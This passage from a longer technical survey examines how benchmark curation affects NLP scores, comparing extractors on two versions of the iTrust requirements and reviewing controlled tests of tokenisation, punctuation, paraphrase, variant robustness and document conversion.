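- the rules for keeping and dropping sentences, with the number dropped under each rule
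- each kind of edit, with an example before and after and the number of sentences affected
- who or what made the edits, and whether anyone checked that the meaning was unchanged
- whether the builder chose the edits after seeing a particular system fail
- the number of sentences before and after splitting, and the definition of the items counted
- which intermediate results, such as sentence boundaries or word classes, the test supplies
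- the score of at least one system on both the original and the edited version of the same sentences

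## One requirements document in two curated versions

Neither Text2Policy paper gives a score on the unedited iTrust requirements, but a second version of the document allows an indirect comparison. In *Relation Extraction for Inferring Access Control Rules from Natural Language Artifacts*, Slankas, Xiao and colleagues (2014) tested their rule extractor, ACRE, on requirements they took from the project's wiki and on the version made for Text2Policy. Later researchers have reused both versions.

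### How the versions differ

The researchers prepared the ACRE version only lightly. They converted it to plain text and corrected line breaks and other formatting faults, and they mention no rewriting of sentences. It keeps the introduction, the glossary and other sections outside the use cases, which they say makes it more like specifications in industry. The Text2Policy version contains only the use cases, and Slankas and colleagues confirm that it simplifies complex sentences to suit Text2Policy's parser. Two of the four authors had also written the Text2Policy paper, so their account is close to first-hand.

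| | Text2Policy version | ACRE version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Edited use cases | Project wiki |
| Sentences | 471 | 1,160 |
| Access-control sentences, 2014 count | 418 | 550 |
| Rules per access-control sentence, 2014 count | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Access-control sentences, 2026 count | 234 | 362 |

Access-control sentences in the ACRE version each contain about 60% more rules on average. Splitting long sentences would produce this kind of difference, but the extra sections may also contribute.

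The 2014 and 2026 counts of access-control sentences differ because they use different definitions. The 2014 count included any sentence in which someone did something to a resource. Habib and colleagues used a narrower definition for the 2026 count. Their tests leave out half of the Text2Policy version and more than two-thirds of the ACRE version, so neither test set is a raw document.

### ACRE's scores on both versions

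ACRE uses a parser to look for a subject, a verb and an object. It notes which nouns recur, searches for other sentences that connect them, and learns new sentence patterns from what it finds. A classifier trained on other documents rejects unlikely patterns. The researchers kept both iTrust versions out of the classifier's training data when testing on either one.

ACRE's F1 for extracting rules was 77% on the Text2Policy version and 67% on the ACRE version. Precision fell from 80% to 75% and recall from 75% to 60%, so the drop came mainly from missed rules. Slankas and colleagues give two reasons for the better result on the Text2Policy version: it repeats the same subjects and resources, and splitting its complex sentences left fewer complicated patterns to discover. Only the splitting concerns editing, and they didn't measure the two effects separately. They also found that ACRE works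 better on longer documents, which should have favoured the ACRE version.

The selection of sentences affected ACRE's scores for finding access-control sentences. Its F1 was 98% on the Text2Policy version and 88% on the ACRE version, but 89% of the sentences in the Text2Policy version counted as access-control sentences. A program that picked every sentence would have scored 94% on that version and 64% on the ACRE version. ACRE beat this trivial method by 24 points on the ACRE version, but by only four on the Text2Policy version, where its score was higher.

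### The later systems and their task

The two studies published by Habib and colleagues in November 2026 use both iTrust versions and two smaller documents, one for the CyberChair conference-management system and one for an IBM course-registration system. The task is to turn each sentence into rules for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a US standard that stores a policy as a network of users, resources and the links between them. NGAC has four kinds of rule. The table uses simplified examples and counts sentences by their main type.

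| Rule type | Example | Text2Policy version | ACRE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Doctors can update the patient record | 168 | 238 |
| Prohibition | The HCP cannot edit the patient's ID number | 12 | 7 |
| Obligation | When a record changes, the system e-mails the administrator | 9 | 36 |
| Assignment | LHCPs are HCPs with limited privileges | 45 | 81 |

Text2NGAC, the system in the first study, has one commercial language model choose the type of rule after the rewriting step, and several models vote when that choice is uncertain. Once the rules are extracted, the system runs five checks on the finished network. These mostly test whether the network is well formed, so they are weak at detecting misread sentences. When Habib and colleagues deliberately gave rules too broad a resource, such as the whole patient record instead of the ID number, the checks caught 9.2% of these errors.

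NGAC-IR, the subject of the second study, has an openly available model fill in a fixed form for each sentence. The form records who may, must or must not do what, with which resource and under what condition. An ordinary program then builds the network. A final check turns each rule back into English and uses a model to judge whether the rule is stated in the source sentence. This check only flags doubtful rules for a person to review, so the scores below are for the system's output before any human correction.

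The second study compares NGAC-IR with four other systems. For Text2NGAC, it uses the published output. Direct extraction predicts the rule type separately, then has the same model as NGAC-IR write the rules without the form. Code4Policy has a model fill in a template that covers only permissions and prohibitions. The fourth system, from *Synthesizing and Analyzing Attribute-Based Access Control Model Generated from Natural Language Policy Statements* (Abdelgawad, Ray and colleagues, 2023), is a rule-based extractor with no language model and is included only in the test of rule types.

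### Scores on the two versions

The first four rows give the percentage of sentences whose output was faithful. The last row gives the percentage for which the rule-based extractor chose the right rule type.

| System | Text2Policy version (234 sentences) | ACRE version (351 sentences) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGAC-IR | 97.4 | 93.4 | 4.0 |
| Direct extraction | 97.4 | 86.0 | 11.4 |
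| Text2NGAC | 96.6 | 84.9 | 11.7 |
| Code4Policy | 91.5 | 79.5 | 12.0 |
| Rule-based extractor (rule type) | 73.9 | 59.3 | 14.6 |

All five did worse on the ACRE version. The choice of version also affects how the systems compare. NGAC-IR and direct extraction tie on the Text2Policy version, with six errors each, but on the ACRE version NGAC-IR makes 23 errors and direct extraction makes 49, a difference of 7.4 points. Testing only on the edited text would have given no reason to prefer NGAC-IR.

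The 7.4-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 2.3 points even if the two systems' errors were independent. The tie is less certain, because with 234 sentences and so few errors, a true difference of up to about three points could easily go undetected.

The tie also depends on the language model. When Habib and colleagues repeated the comparison with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, NGAC-IR led by 6.8 points on the Text2Policy version and 12.6 on the ACRE version. So the edited text can show a difference between the two methods, but a smaller one, and none when both score close to the maximum.

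The ACRE column leaves out 11 of the 362 sentences because the answer key has no rule for them. Including them would put NGAC-IR's score between 90.6%, if it failed on all 11, and 93.6%, if it handled them all correctly, which is still below its score on the Text2Policy version.

### How much of the gap could come from editing

The gap between the scores combines any effect of editing with the effects of other differences between the texts. The ACRE version contains material that was never in the use cases, and the wiki may have held a later revision of the document. Nobody has matched the sentences across the two versions, so the scores don't compare the same sentences before and after editing.

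One such difference is the mix of rule types. Obligations make up 4% of the Text2Policy version but 10% of the scored ACRE sentences, and they are difficult because the system must identify both an event and a response. If direct extraction had failed on all 36 obligations in the ACRE version, it would have made 13 errors on the other 315 sentences. With the Text2Policy version's share of obligations, it would then have scored about 92%. Obligations could therefore account for at most about six points of its 11.4-point gap. For NGAC-IR, failure on every obligation would account for the entire four-point gap.

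The rule-based extractor is a better test because Habib and colleagues report its accuracy on permissions alone, which was 91.1% on the Text2Policy version and 75.6% on the ACRE version. The gap is therefore just as large within a single rule type.

The extractor's labeling rules may explain why. Abdelgawad and colleagues programmed it to label a sentence an obligation if the parser finds an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "when" or "if". If there is none, it labels the sentence a prohibition if it finds a negation or a word such as "forbid". It labels most of the remaining sentences permissions. A permission with a condition is therefore likely to be mislabeled. For example, the extractor would probably label "When the visit ends, the nurse can update the record" an obligation. The edits made for Text2Policy would have separated some of these clauses from the main sentence.

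This is good evidence that sentence structure accounts for much of the extractor's gap. But it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the editors, because the use cases may already have had simpler sentences than the rest of the wiki, and the parser may have made mistakes.

Conditions may also explain why NGAC-IR lost so little. Its format can record them, while the rule format used by Text2NGAC and direct extraction cannot. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it.

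The two versions also differ in ambiguity. Text2NGAC flagged and rewrote 28.6% of the sentences in the Text2Policy version and 39.5% of those in the ACRE version. Editing may have caused part of this difference, since the system flags compound sentences and the editors had split some of them. If so, reducing ambiguity is one way editing raised the scores, and adjusting for ambiguity would remove part of the effect under study. In any case, the difference in the share of flagged sentences is too small to explain the gap in scores. It would account for less than four points even if all 49 of direct extraction's errors on the ACRE version fell on flagged sentences.

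Human annotators also agreed more on the Text2Policy version than on the ACRE version. When a second person classified the sentences by rule type, Cohen's kappa was 0.93 for the Text2Policy version and 0.82 for the ACRE version. For the 2014 annotations, three people decided only whether each sentence contained a rule. Their agreement, measured by the related Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for the Text2Policy version and 0.58 for the ACRE version.

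Low agreement can lower a system's score in two ways. The sentences may be harder to interpret, or the answer key may contain more mistakes, so that correct outputs count as wrong. Mistakes in the key can affect the rule-based extractor's results, which depend on it. They can't directly lower the faithfulness scores, which don't use the key, but the people marking the outputs still had to interpret the same doubtful sentences.

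Habib and colleagues checked whether contested labels affected Text2NGAC's exact-match score on the ACRE version. The system scored 99.4% on the 318 sentences where the second annotator agreed with the key and 97.0% on the 33 where the annotator disagreed, so the contested sentences made little difference to the total. This may reflect how closely the system followed the key more than the quality of the labels.

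Editing probably accounts for part of the gap between the versions. The results for permissions, the number of rules per sentence and the 2014 researchers' explanation all support this, but none of them quantifies the effect.

### A classifier trained on the ACRE version

Habib and colleagues also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict a sentence's rule type. They trained it on the 362 labelled sentences of the ACRE version and tested it on the other documents. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each rule type, so a type with ten sentences counts as much as one with two hundred.

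| Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| ACRE version (the training sentences) | 0.842 |
| Text2Policy version | 0.608 |
| CyberChair | 0.422 |
| IBM course registration | 0.291 |

The classifier had already seen the sentences behind the 0.842 score, together with their correct labels. As Habib and colleagues point out, it could score well by memorising them. This makes 0.842 an unfair baseline, so the 23-point drop is not a fair measure of the effect of moving to another version of the same document.

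A fair baseline would be BERT's score when trained on some of the ACRE sentences and tested on the rest. That score could be well below 0.842, in which case part of the apparent loss would occur with any sentences the model hadn't seen in training. The study does report a held-out score of 0.910 on ACRE sentences, but that is for a different and much larger model trained on a mixture of all four datasets, so it can't replace the missing baseline for BERT.

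The 0.608 may itself be flattering. Both versions come from the same requirements, so some test sentences could be close copies of training sentences.

Macro-F1 also gives great weight to a few sentences here. The classifier scored zero on prohibitions in all three new texts. If the average covers all four rule types, the zero on the Text2Policy version's 12 prohibitions removed a quarter of the possible score, and the classifier averaged about 0.81 on the other three types. It also scored zero on obligations in two texts. These must be CyberChair and the IBM document, because a second zero would have limited the Text2Policy version's score to 0.5, and it scored higher. The IBM document has four prohibitions and one obligation, so five of its 75 sentences determine half the score. CyberChair has no prohibitions, so a zero there doesn't show that the classifier missed any.

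The results are still poor enough to show that this classifier wouldn't be reliable on a new document. Habib and colleagues tried other training settings, and none raised the score on CyberChair or the IBM document above 0.52. But the drop from 0.842 doesn't measure the effect of curation.

### Exact match and faithfulness on the same outputs

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of text. Here are the exact-match and faithfulness scores for three of the systems, in percent:

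| System | Exact match, Text2Policy version | Exact match, ACRE version | Faithful, Text2Policy version | Faithful, ACRE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGAC-IR | 53.0 | 37.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| Direct extraction | 50.0 | 29.6 | 97.4 | 86.0 |
| Text2NGAC | 99.6 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 84.9 |

Text2NGAC did almost equally well on both versions by exact match, but its faithfulness score was 11.7 points lower on the ACRE version. NGAC-IR's scores on the two versions differed by 16 points on exact match and only four on faithfulness.

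Across all four documents, which have 714 scored sentences, NGAC-IR matched the key exactly on 44.5% and was faithful on 95.7%. So at least 365 of its outputs were acceptable readings that differed from the key. Some differed only in a name, but others followed a different convention. For example, "the system displays the list" can be read as an assignment, because the list belongs to the system, or as an obligation, because the system has to display it.

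Text2NGAC, by contrast, differed from the key on only seven of the 714 sentences, yet the markers found errors in 70 of its outputs. Some of the outputs they marked wrong must therefore have matched the key, so the key is also wrong on those sentences by the markers' standard.

If both studies scored the same outputs, the published figures give a minimum number of answers in the key that fail the faithfulness test. On the ACRE version, Text2NGAC differed from the key on three sentences but had 53 marked errors, so at least 50 of the key's 351 answers (14%) fail. On the Text2Policy version, at least seven of 234 (3%) fail. The key is apparently less reliable for the ACRE version, which was less heavily edited. This fits the lower agreement between annotators on that version.

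Some of these failures may come from a change of convention between the two studies. The marking guide treats "The LHCP is presented with a list" as giving that person permission to view the list, and counts an output as an error if it records only that the list belongs to the system. If the older key treated such sentences as assignments, Text2NGAC would match it and still fail the later test. Habib and colleagues describe the types of error NGAC-IR made but not those Text2NGAC made, so it is unclear how many of the 70 arose this way.

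The answer key can also be less precise than the output being scored. In one iTrust sentence, the LHCP "receives messages in the message inbox". The key records this as permission to read the system, while Text2NGAC's output named the message inbox. Exact-match scoring counted the more specific answer as an error.

Text2NGAC's very high exact-match score is probably due partly to naming conventions that it shares with the answer key, and the paper lists this circularity as the main internal threat to its results. Its defence is that both sets of conventions derive from the published definitions in the NGAC standard. That may explain the agreement on rule types, but it explains less convincingly why the names of actions and resources agree so closely. The paper also reports that some test sentences appeared word for word in the model's instructions, including 19 from the Text2Policy version.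 Leaving these out changed the score by less than one point on every document.

Exact match can rank two systems in the opposite order from faithfulness. On CyberChair's 54 sentences, a version of direct extraction that received the correct rule type matched the key on 74.1%, against 29.6% for NGAC-IR. But NGAC-IR was faithful on all 54, while direct extraction was faithful on 79.6%. The examples in direct extraction's instructions followed the annotators' conventions, which helped it match the key.

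The faithfulness measure has weaknesses too. The authors, helped by a language model, marked their own new system alongside the others. They worked blind and gave identical outputs the same mark, which makes deliberate or unconscious favouritism harder. But NGAC-IR can record conditions that some other systems can't, so its outputs may sometimes have been recognisable. Blind marking also doesn't prevent bias from a marking guide whose conventions happen to suit one system. The authors did only one round of marking, so they couldn't measure how often independent markers would agree.

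The scores also depend on how strict the marking is, because an output with a minor problem, such as a slightly too general name, still counts as faithful. If only outputs with no problems count, NGAC-IR scores 88.0% on the Text2Policy version and 72.4% on the ACRE version, a gap of about 16 points. Text2NGAC, the older system, scores slightly higher on the edited Text2Policy version, at 88.9%, but about 24 points lower on the ACRE version, at 64.7%.

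## Controlled tests of the same text with and without preparation

The two iTrust versions contain different sentences, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to editing alone. In a controlled test, the evaluator runs one system twice on the same content and changes only the preparation. Because the items are the same both times, selection, topic and genre can't contribute to the difference in scores, which therefore measures only the effect of editing.

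Using the same items twice also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a system gets 150 of 200 sentences right after cleaning and 138 right before it. If the two scores came from different samples of 200 sentences, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance. With the same sentences, the evaluator can count how many results changed in each direction. Suppose 14 sentences were right only after cleaning and two were right only before it. If each change were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would come up about once in 240 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

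### Scoring when the boundaries differ

One can test a parser by running it on gold input and then on the same text in raw form. The two results are hard to compare because the usual scoring program identifies a phrase by the positions of its first and last words, and those positions shift when a tokeniser splits the text differently from the answer key.

Dridan and Oepen's paper uses the sentence "They didn't." as its running example. The key splits it into four tokens: "They", "did", "n't" and the full stop. Suppose a system's tokeniser leaves "didn't" whole, giving three tokens, and the parser then finds exactly the right structure. In the table, positions are counted between tokens or characters, starting from 0.

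| Phrase | Tokens in the key | Tokens in the output | Characters in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0–4 | 0–3 | 0–12 |
| "They" | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–4 |
| "didn't" | 1–3 | 1–2 | 5–11 |

Scoring by token position matches only one of the three phrases, and any later phrase would also be off by one. Scoring by character position matches all three, because a character's position in the document doesn't depend on how a program divides the text.

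Dridan and Oepen recorded each phrase as a start, an end and a label, with both positions counted in the raw text. Tokens and sentences fit the same format, so one program can score every processing step. Parser output and answer keys often contain altered characters, such as codes in place of brackets or curly quotation marks in place of straight ones, so they wrote a tool that aligns each version with the raw document and allows for the common substitutions.

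### Three parsers on gold and automatic boundaries

They tested three parsers widely used at the time, all built for newspaper text, on newspaper articles, the Brown corpus (a collection of American English from many genres) and web text. Each parser ran first on text with gold sentence and token boundaries, then on raw text with its usual tools. The Stanford parser split the text into sentences itself, and a separate program did this for the other two. In a third run, they used the best splitter and tokeniser they had found for each kind of text. The scores are F1 for labelled phrases.

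| Text | Boundaries | Charniak-Johnson | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Gold | 90.9 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
| | Usual tools | 86.4 | 88.4 | 83.8 |
| | Best tools | 89.9 | 88.8 | 84.5 |
| Brown | Gold | 82.7 | 82.2 | 77.1 |
| | Usual tools | 81.2 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| | Best tools | 82.7 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| Web | Gold | 78.3 | 76.2 | 73.6 |
| | Usual tools | 74.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |
| | Best tools | 77.7 | 76.3 | 72.4 |

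Without gold boundaries, the Charniak-Johnson parser lost 4.5 points on newspaper text and the Berkeley parser lost 1.4, which reversed their ranking. The same reversal occurred on the other two texts, so anyone who chose Charniak-Johnson for its gold scores and ran it as supplied would have had the less accurate parser on all three.

The main cause was the tokeniser built into Charniak-Johnson, which made at least one mistake in 13% of newspaper sentences, against about 5% for the other two. Replacing it recovered 3.5 of the 4.5 points and put the parser back in first place everywhere. With better tools, Berkeley recovered only 0.4 of its 1.4 points on newspaper text, and Stanford 0.7 of its 1.6. The ranking by gold scores was therefore correct only for users who knew to replace Charniak-Johnson's tokeniser, which the gold scores did not measure.

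On the Brown corpus, two of the parsers scored higher with automatic boundaries than with gold ones, Stanford by 0.6 points and Berkeley by 0.1. Dridan and Oepen suggest that the Brown annotators followed slightly different conventions for dividing words from those in the newspaper collection. The parsers had been trained on the newspaper conventions, and the automatic tokenisers followed them too, so their tokens could suit a parser better than the gold ones. Dridan and Oepen didn't test this hypothesis separately. If it is right, gold input is correct only by the conventions of its own corpus, and a parser trained on different conventions may perform worse on it.

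On web text, bad sentence boundaries apparently lowered parser scores by a few points, and familiar tokens from the automatic tokenizer probably made up most of the loss. With the best tools, Charniak-Johnson lost 0.6 points and Berkeley lost nothing, even though the Stanford splitter found only 12,914 sentences where the annotators had marked 16,622. When the researchers supplied gold sentence boundaries but kept the automatic tokens, scores rose by 2 to 4 points. Adding that gain to the best-tools scores would put all three parsers above their results on fully gold input.

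### Parsing contests on raw text

Parsing contests later started from raw text. The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) ran one in 2017 and another in 2018. In the second, 25 teams parsed 82 test sets in 57 languages without gold boundaries or word classes (Zeman, Hajič and colleagues, 2018, *CoNLL 2018 Shared Task*).

The scoring program again matched the system's words to the key by their characters. A link between two words could count as correct only if both words matched. The score was the F1 for words with a correct link and label. A missing or extra sentence boundary had no separate penalty, but it always made at least one link wrong.

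The organisers' baseline program found words with an average F1 of 97.0% and sentences with 83.0%. About a third of the teams used its boundaries. Zeman and colleagues write that the effect of segmentation on the parsing scores is hard to prove for most languages. It probably mattered in Vietnamese, where spaces separate syllables rather than words. The best team in Vietnamese led the next by 6 points on finding words and by 7 to 8 on parsing. But the contest compared different systems on the same raw text, so that team may also have had a better parser.

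The first contest included several languages for which the teams had almost no training data. For these languages, the organisers supplied automatic word boundaries and word classes, produced by models trained on other parts of the test data. Three of the languages, Buryat, Kurmanji and Upper Sorbian, were used again in 2018 without this help, and scores on them were lower. Zeman and colleagues call the earlier conditions unrealistic. The supplied boundaries were much better than any a user could have obtained for a language with so little data, even though they weren't gold.

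Some developers publish this controlled comparison for their own parsers. Universal Dependencies' *Baseline results* page for the 2017 contest gives scores in three settings: raw text, gold boundaries, and gold boundaries with gold word classes and base forms. *UDPipe 1 Models*, from the ÚFAL linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, covers the same settings for later versions of that parser, so a user can look up how much automatic boundaries lower the scores in a particular language. Stanford NLP's *Model Performance* gives only end-to-end scores for Stanza.

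An end-to-end score removes the advantage of gold input, but it still depends on which texts were selected for the test. The text used to test Stanza includes few headings like "Recapture of the bridge", so Stanza's mistakes on them barely affect its published scores.

### Removing and adding punctuation

Real text also differs from test text in its punctuation, which people often leave out or use for effect. In *Nightmare at test time*, Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein (2018) removed every full stop and comma from a standard set of newspaper sentences. The words and the links between them stayed the same, and the scores ignored punctuation marks, so the runs with and without full stops and commas tested the same links.

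| Parser | Type | With punctuation | Without | Points lost | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUParser | Neural | 91.8 | 86.9 | 4.9 | 60% |
| KGraphs | Neural | 91.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Stanford | Neural | 87.0 | 81.6 | 5.4 | 42% |
| TurboParser | Older | 89.4 | 85.2 | 4.2 | 40% |
| MaltParser | Older | 85.8 | 80.5 | 5.3 | 37% |

(The Stanford parser here is a later neural one, not the parser in the 2013 test.)

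All five lost 4 to 5 points. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that neural parsers are more sensitive to punctuation than older ones. The neural parsers did have larger percentage increases in errors, partly because the best of them made so few to begin with, but the two groups overlap in points lost.

Extra punctuation lowered performance more. When the researchers inserted commas and full stops, each with a 10% chance at every word, UUParser's score fell to 79.4%.

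They also trained a version of UUParser that ignored full stops and commas. It scored 89.8% in every condition because it never used the marks that changed. The ordinary version scored 2 points higher on clean text but 2.9 points lower on text without punctuation. A benchmark of well-punctuated sentences would therefore favour the ordinary version, even for a user whose documents have no punctuation.

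The advantage was smaller on real text. On four samples of informal writing with missing or unusual punctuation, the version that ignored punctuation did better on three, by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and worse on the fourth, by 0.6 points. Informal writing also has unusual spelling and vocabulary, and ignoring punctuation doesn't help with those.

### Rewriting the sentences

Current language models split text into tokens themselves, so gold tokens are of little use to them. Controlled tests of these models more often change the wording of a sentence or the image of a page than the tokenization.

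Habib and colleagues tested the effect of Text2NGAC's rewriting step by giving one language model the same instructions with and without the rewritten sentences and scoring its output by exact match. They didn't test the full system with the step switched off.

| Document | Sentences | Rewritten by the system | With rewriting | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTrust, Text2Policy version | 234 | 67 | 58.5% | 51.3% |
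| CyberChair | 54 | 21 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| IBM course registration | 75 | 14 | 58.7% | 61.3% |

Omitting the rewriting lowered accuracy on the iTrust text by 7.3 points, a net loss of 17 correct sentences that is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). If the loss came only from the 67 rewritten sentences, rewriting raised accuracy on those by about 25 points. Rewriting made no significant difference on the other two documents. One of them, CyberChair, had the largest share of rewritten sentences of the three, so the amount of rewriting didn't predict its benefit, although a test on 54 sentences could miss a moderate effect.

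The iTrust sentences in this test had already been edited in 2012 for Text2Policy, so the 7.3 points are the benefit of preparing them a second time. The effect of the first round remains unknown. The experiment also left out the ACRE version, where the system had rewritten the largest share of sentences and where rewriting might well have helped most.

The result also depends on the version of the language model, so a measured benefit of preparation may disappear when the model is updated. With an earlier version of the same model, Habib and colleagues measured much larger effects. Removing a different aid, a search for background information on the document's subject, lowered the score on the iTrust text by 62.4 points, and they report that removing the rewriting had effects of similar size. With the newer version, removing the search did not lower the score. They suggest that the newer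 model had learned to do much of this work without the aids. That explanation fits CyberChair, where the model's score with all its aids rose from 83.3% to 87.0%, but it fits the other two documents poorly, because the newer version scored more than 20 points lower on them than the old one with the same aids.

### Paraphrasing the sentences

The same study also tested whether the system could handle reworded rules. A language model paraphrased 40 sentences from each of the three documents. The paraphrases were meant to preserve who may do what, and a second model discarded those that changed the meaning, leaving 36 to 38 pairs per document. The system then extracted rules from both the original and the paraphrased sentences.

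Exact-match scoring overstates the effect. If the original says "send" and the paraphrase says "submit", the system copies "submit" and is marked wrong. The researchers therefore also scored the outputs by meaning, using a language model and a manual check. They accepted synonyms but not changes to the rule.

| System and document | Exact match: original | Exact match: paraphrase | By meaning: original | By meaning: paraphrase |
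|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, iTrust | 58.3% | 8.3% | 80.6% | 61.1% |
| One model, CyberChair | 89.5% | 47.4% | 92.1% | 73.7% |
| One model, IBM | 58.3% | 22.2% | 66.7% | 52.8% |
| Full system, CyberChair | 47.4% | 21.1% | 50.0% | 42.1% |

When scored by meaning, the single model lost 14 to 19 points. The loss is clear on iTrust and CyberChair, but the 95% interval for the IBM document just includes zero. The full system lost 7.9 points, with an interval from a 21-point loss to a 5-point gain. That interval is too wide to establish whether the full system handles new wording better than the single model.

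In the last row, the full system matched the key on only 47.4% of the original sentences in this sample, compared with 98.1% of CyberChair sentences in the published results. The rerun used fewer models, in newer versions. The system processed both sentences in each pair under the same conditions, so the comparison still fairly measures the loss from paraphrasing, but the published score was evidently a poor guide to the system's performance after its models changed.

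The paraphrase probe measures how much of a score depends on the particular wording in the dataset. It doesn't measure performance on raw text, because a paraphrase written by a language model is no closer to raw text than the sentence it replaces. The models may have scored lower on the paraphrases because they had seen the original public documents in training. Habib and colleagues point out that the examples in the instructions and the answer key also follow the original wording, so the test can't separate memorisation from these other causes.

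### Repeated tries and close variants

Rewording can change which items a system gets right even if the average score stays the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. Each task had an original version and three variants with changes such as new names or reordered clauses. The variants were meant to keep the same logic and difficulty, though the right answer could change. The study ran 18 models six times on every version.

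The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

A single mistake can lower the strict score sharply. Suppose a model answers three versions of a task correctly on all six tries and the fourth version correctly on five of six. Its single-try accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries from the six on the fourth version avoid the mistake, so the model's strict score for that task is 5/15, or 33%.

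Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from versions that a model failed every time and half from answers that varied between tries. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8%. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row about 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

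On average, the variants were no harder than the originals. For the top 12 models, accuracy over four tries differed by at most 4.5 points between the two. But when one of these models failed on any version of a task, it usually failed on only one of the four. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant and made few errors on the other three. A benchmark with one version of each question can therefore measure average accuracy correctly but still be a poor predictor of whether a system will handle a particular sentence in a user's document.

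The 86% doesn't apply to ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions and variants that at least one of a small group of earlier models had got wrong. More than half the questions also include an image, and the models were less reliable on those. On the text-only tasks, the strict scores of the top nine models ranged from 83 to 97%. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, but they weren't asked to answer each question 16 times.

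### The same page in three conditions

The largest controlled test of page conversion is PureDocBench, the benchmark in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*. Language models wrote the source code for its pages, such as invoices and medical records, and a browser rendered the code as clean images. Software then made a degraded copy of each page that simulated the effects of ageing, photocopying, poor lighting or compression. For the third version, the researchers photographed printouts, photocopies and screens with phones, or passed screenshots through social media. All three versions of a page share the same answer key.

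Models lost an average of 3.34 points with simulated damage and 11.61 with real capture, but their losses varied widely, and a different model performed best in each condition.

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | **87.16** | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.04 | **81.03** | 74.99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 79.97 | 79.11 | **75.73** |

TeleOCR, a specialised system, led by about four points on clean pages but lost 18 on real captures. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general-purpose model, came sixth on clean pages but lost just over four points on real captures. Someone who chose a system by its clean score and then used it on phone photographs would have done 6.65 points worse than necessary. A few models scored higher on real captures than on clean pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.94 points, and the paper does not explain why.

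The simulated damage correctly showed which type of system would lose the most on real captures. In both conditions, general-purpose models lost the least and specialised systems with several stages lost the most. But the losses were about three and a half times as large on real captures, so an evaluator who had only blurred and compressed clean pages by program would have greatly underestimated them. Even the real captures are mild in one respect, because the pages come from clean source code and contain no decades-old layouts or notes in the margin.

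### From a misread page to a wrong answer

Whether a small drop in conversion accuracy affects the final answer depends on where the errors fall. If a converter drops "not" from "The nurse may not edit the chart", it turns a prohibition into a permission. Ordinary accuracy scores give that word the same weight as any other. *ParseBench-2* (2026) instead ranks conversion errors by severity and counts a lost or added "not" as critical, along with a changed digit in a date or amount.

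Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, tested how such errors affect the answers a system gives. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the part of page conversion that reads the text.) They used 570 documents from industry and one fixed question-answering system, which searched the text and passed the best matches to a language model. They changed only the text, which came from a converter in one run and from a transcription that people had checked in another.

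In one example, someone had struck out "ninety (90)" days in a contract and left "sixty (60)". The converter read every character correctly but omitted the strikethrough, so both numbers appeared side by side in the text. The language model did not identify which deadline applied, and its output attributed the conflict to drafting errors in the contract.

For documents in which formatting carries meaning like this, the converters averaged 82.9% on reading the page, but only about 53% of the answers were right. Pages with watermarks scored 80.5% for reading but 90.2% for answers, because the model could often work out a garbled word from the words around it. The two kinds of document had almost the same reading score, but their answer scores differed by 37 points.

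The errors also affected different steps. With text from one of the strongest converters, PaddleOCR-VL, very wide pages such as project charts lowered both the share of the evidence found and the share of correct answers by about 22 points, so most of the harm probably occurred in the search. For documents with meaningful formatting, the evidence found fell by only 11 points but correct answers fell by 41, because the search usually found the right passage and that passage was misleading.

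Across all document types, answers were correct 73.5% of the time with this converter's text and 89.8% with the checked transcription, a loss of 16 points. The size of the loss is uncertain because another comparison in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* gives the checked transcription a score of 100%. The researchers began with 10,000 documents, found that most had a simple structure, and deliberately filled the test with eleven difficult types, so the result is not an estimate for ordinary office files.

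### Changes that interact

A test that changes one thing at a time can miss damage that appears only when two problems occur together. Suppose a system scores 86% on cleaned requirements. Restoring only the long sentences lowers the score to 80%, and restoring only the slashes and codes lowers it to 82%. If the two effects add up, the score with both restored will be 76%. But a stray code might do little harm in a short sentence and cause serious errors in a long one, in which case the score could be 65%.

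The effects of automatic sentence splitting and automatic tokenization can also offset each other, as Dridan and Oepen's results on web text suggest. The Berkeley parser scored almost as well on fully automatic input as on fully gold input. Only a mixed run, with gold sentences and automatic tokens, showed that automatic sentence splitting lowered its score by several points.

Testing every combination solves the problem when there are only a few changes. Habib and colleagues did this for two of Text2NGAC's aids. On the iTrust text, removing the background search changed nothing, removing the rewriting lowered the score by 7.3 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.0, so the two hardly interacted. Testing two changes takes four runs, but testing ten would take 1,024. With that many, it is more practical to run the system once on the unprepared text and compare that score with the score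 on the fully prepared version, although this comparison can't identify which change caused the difference.

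## Tests on kinds of text the system was not built for

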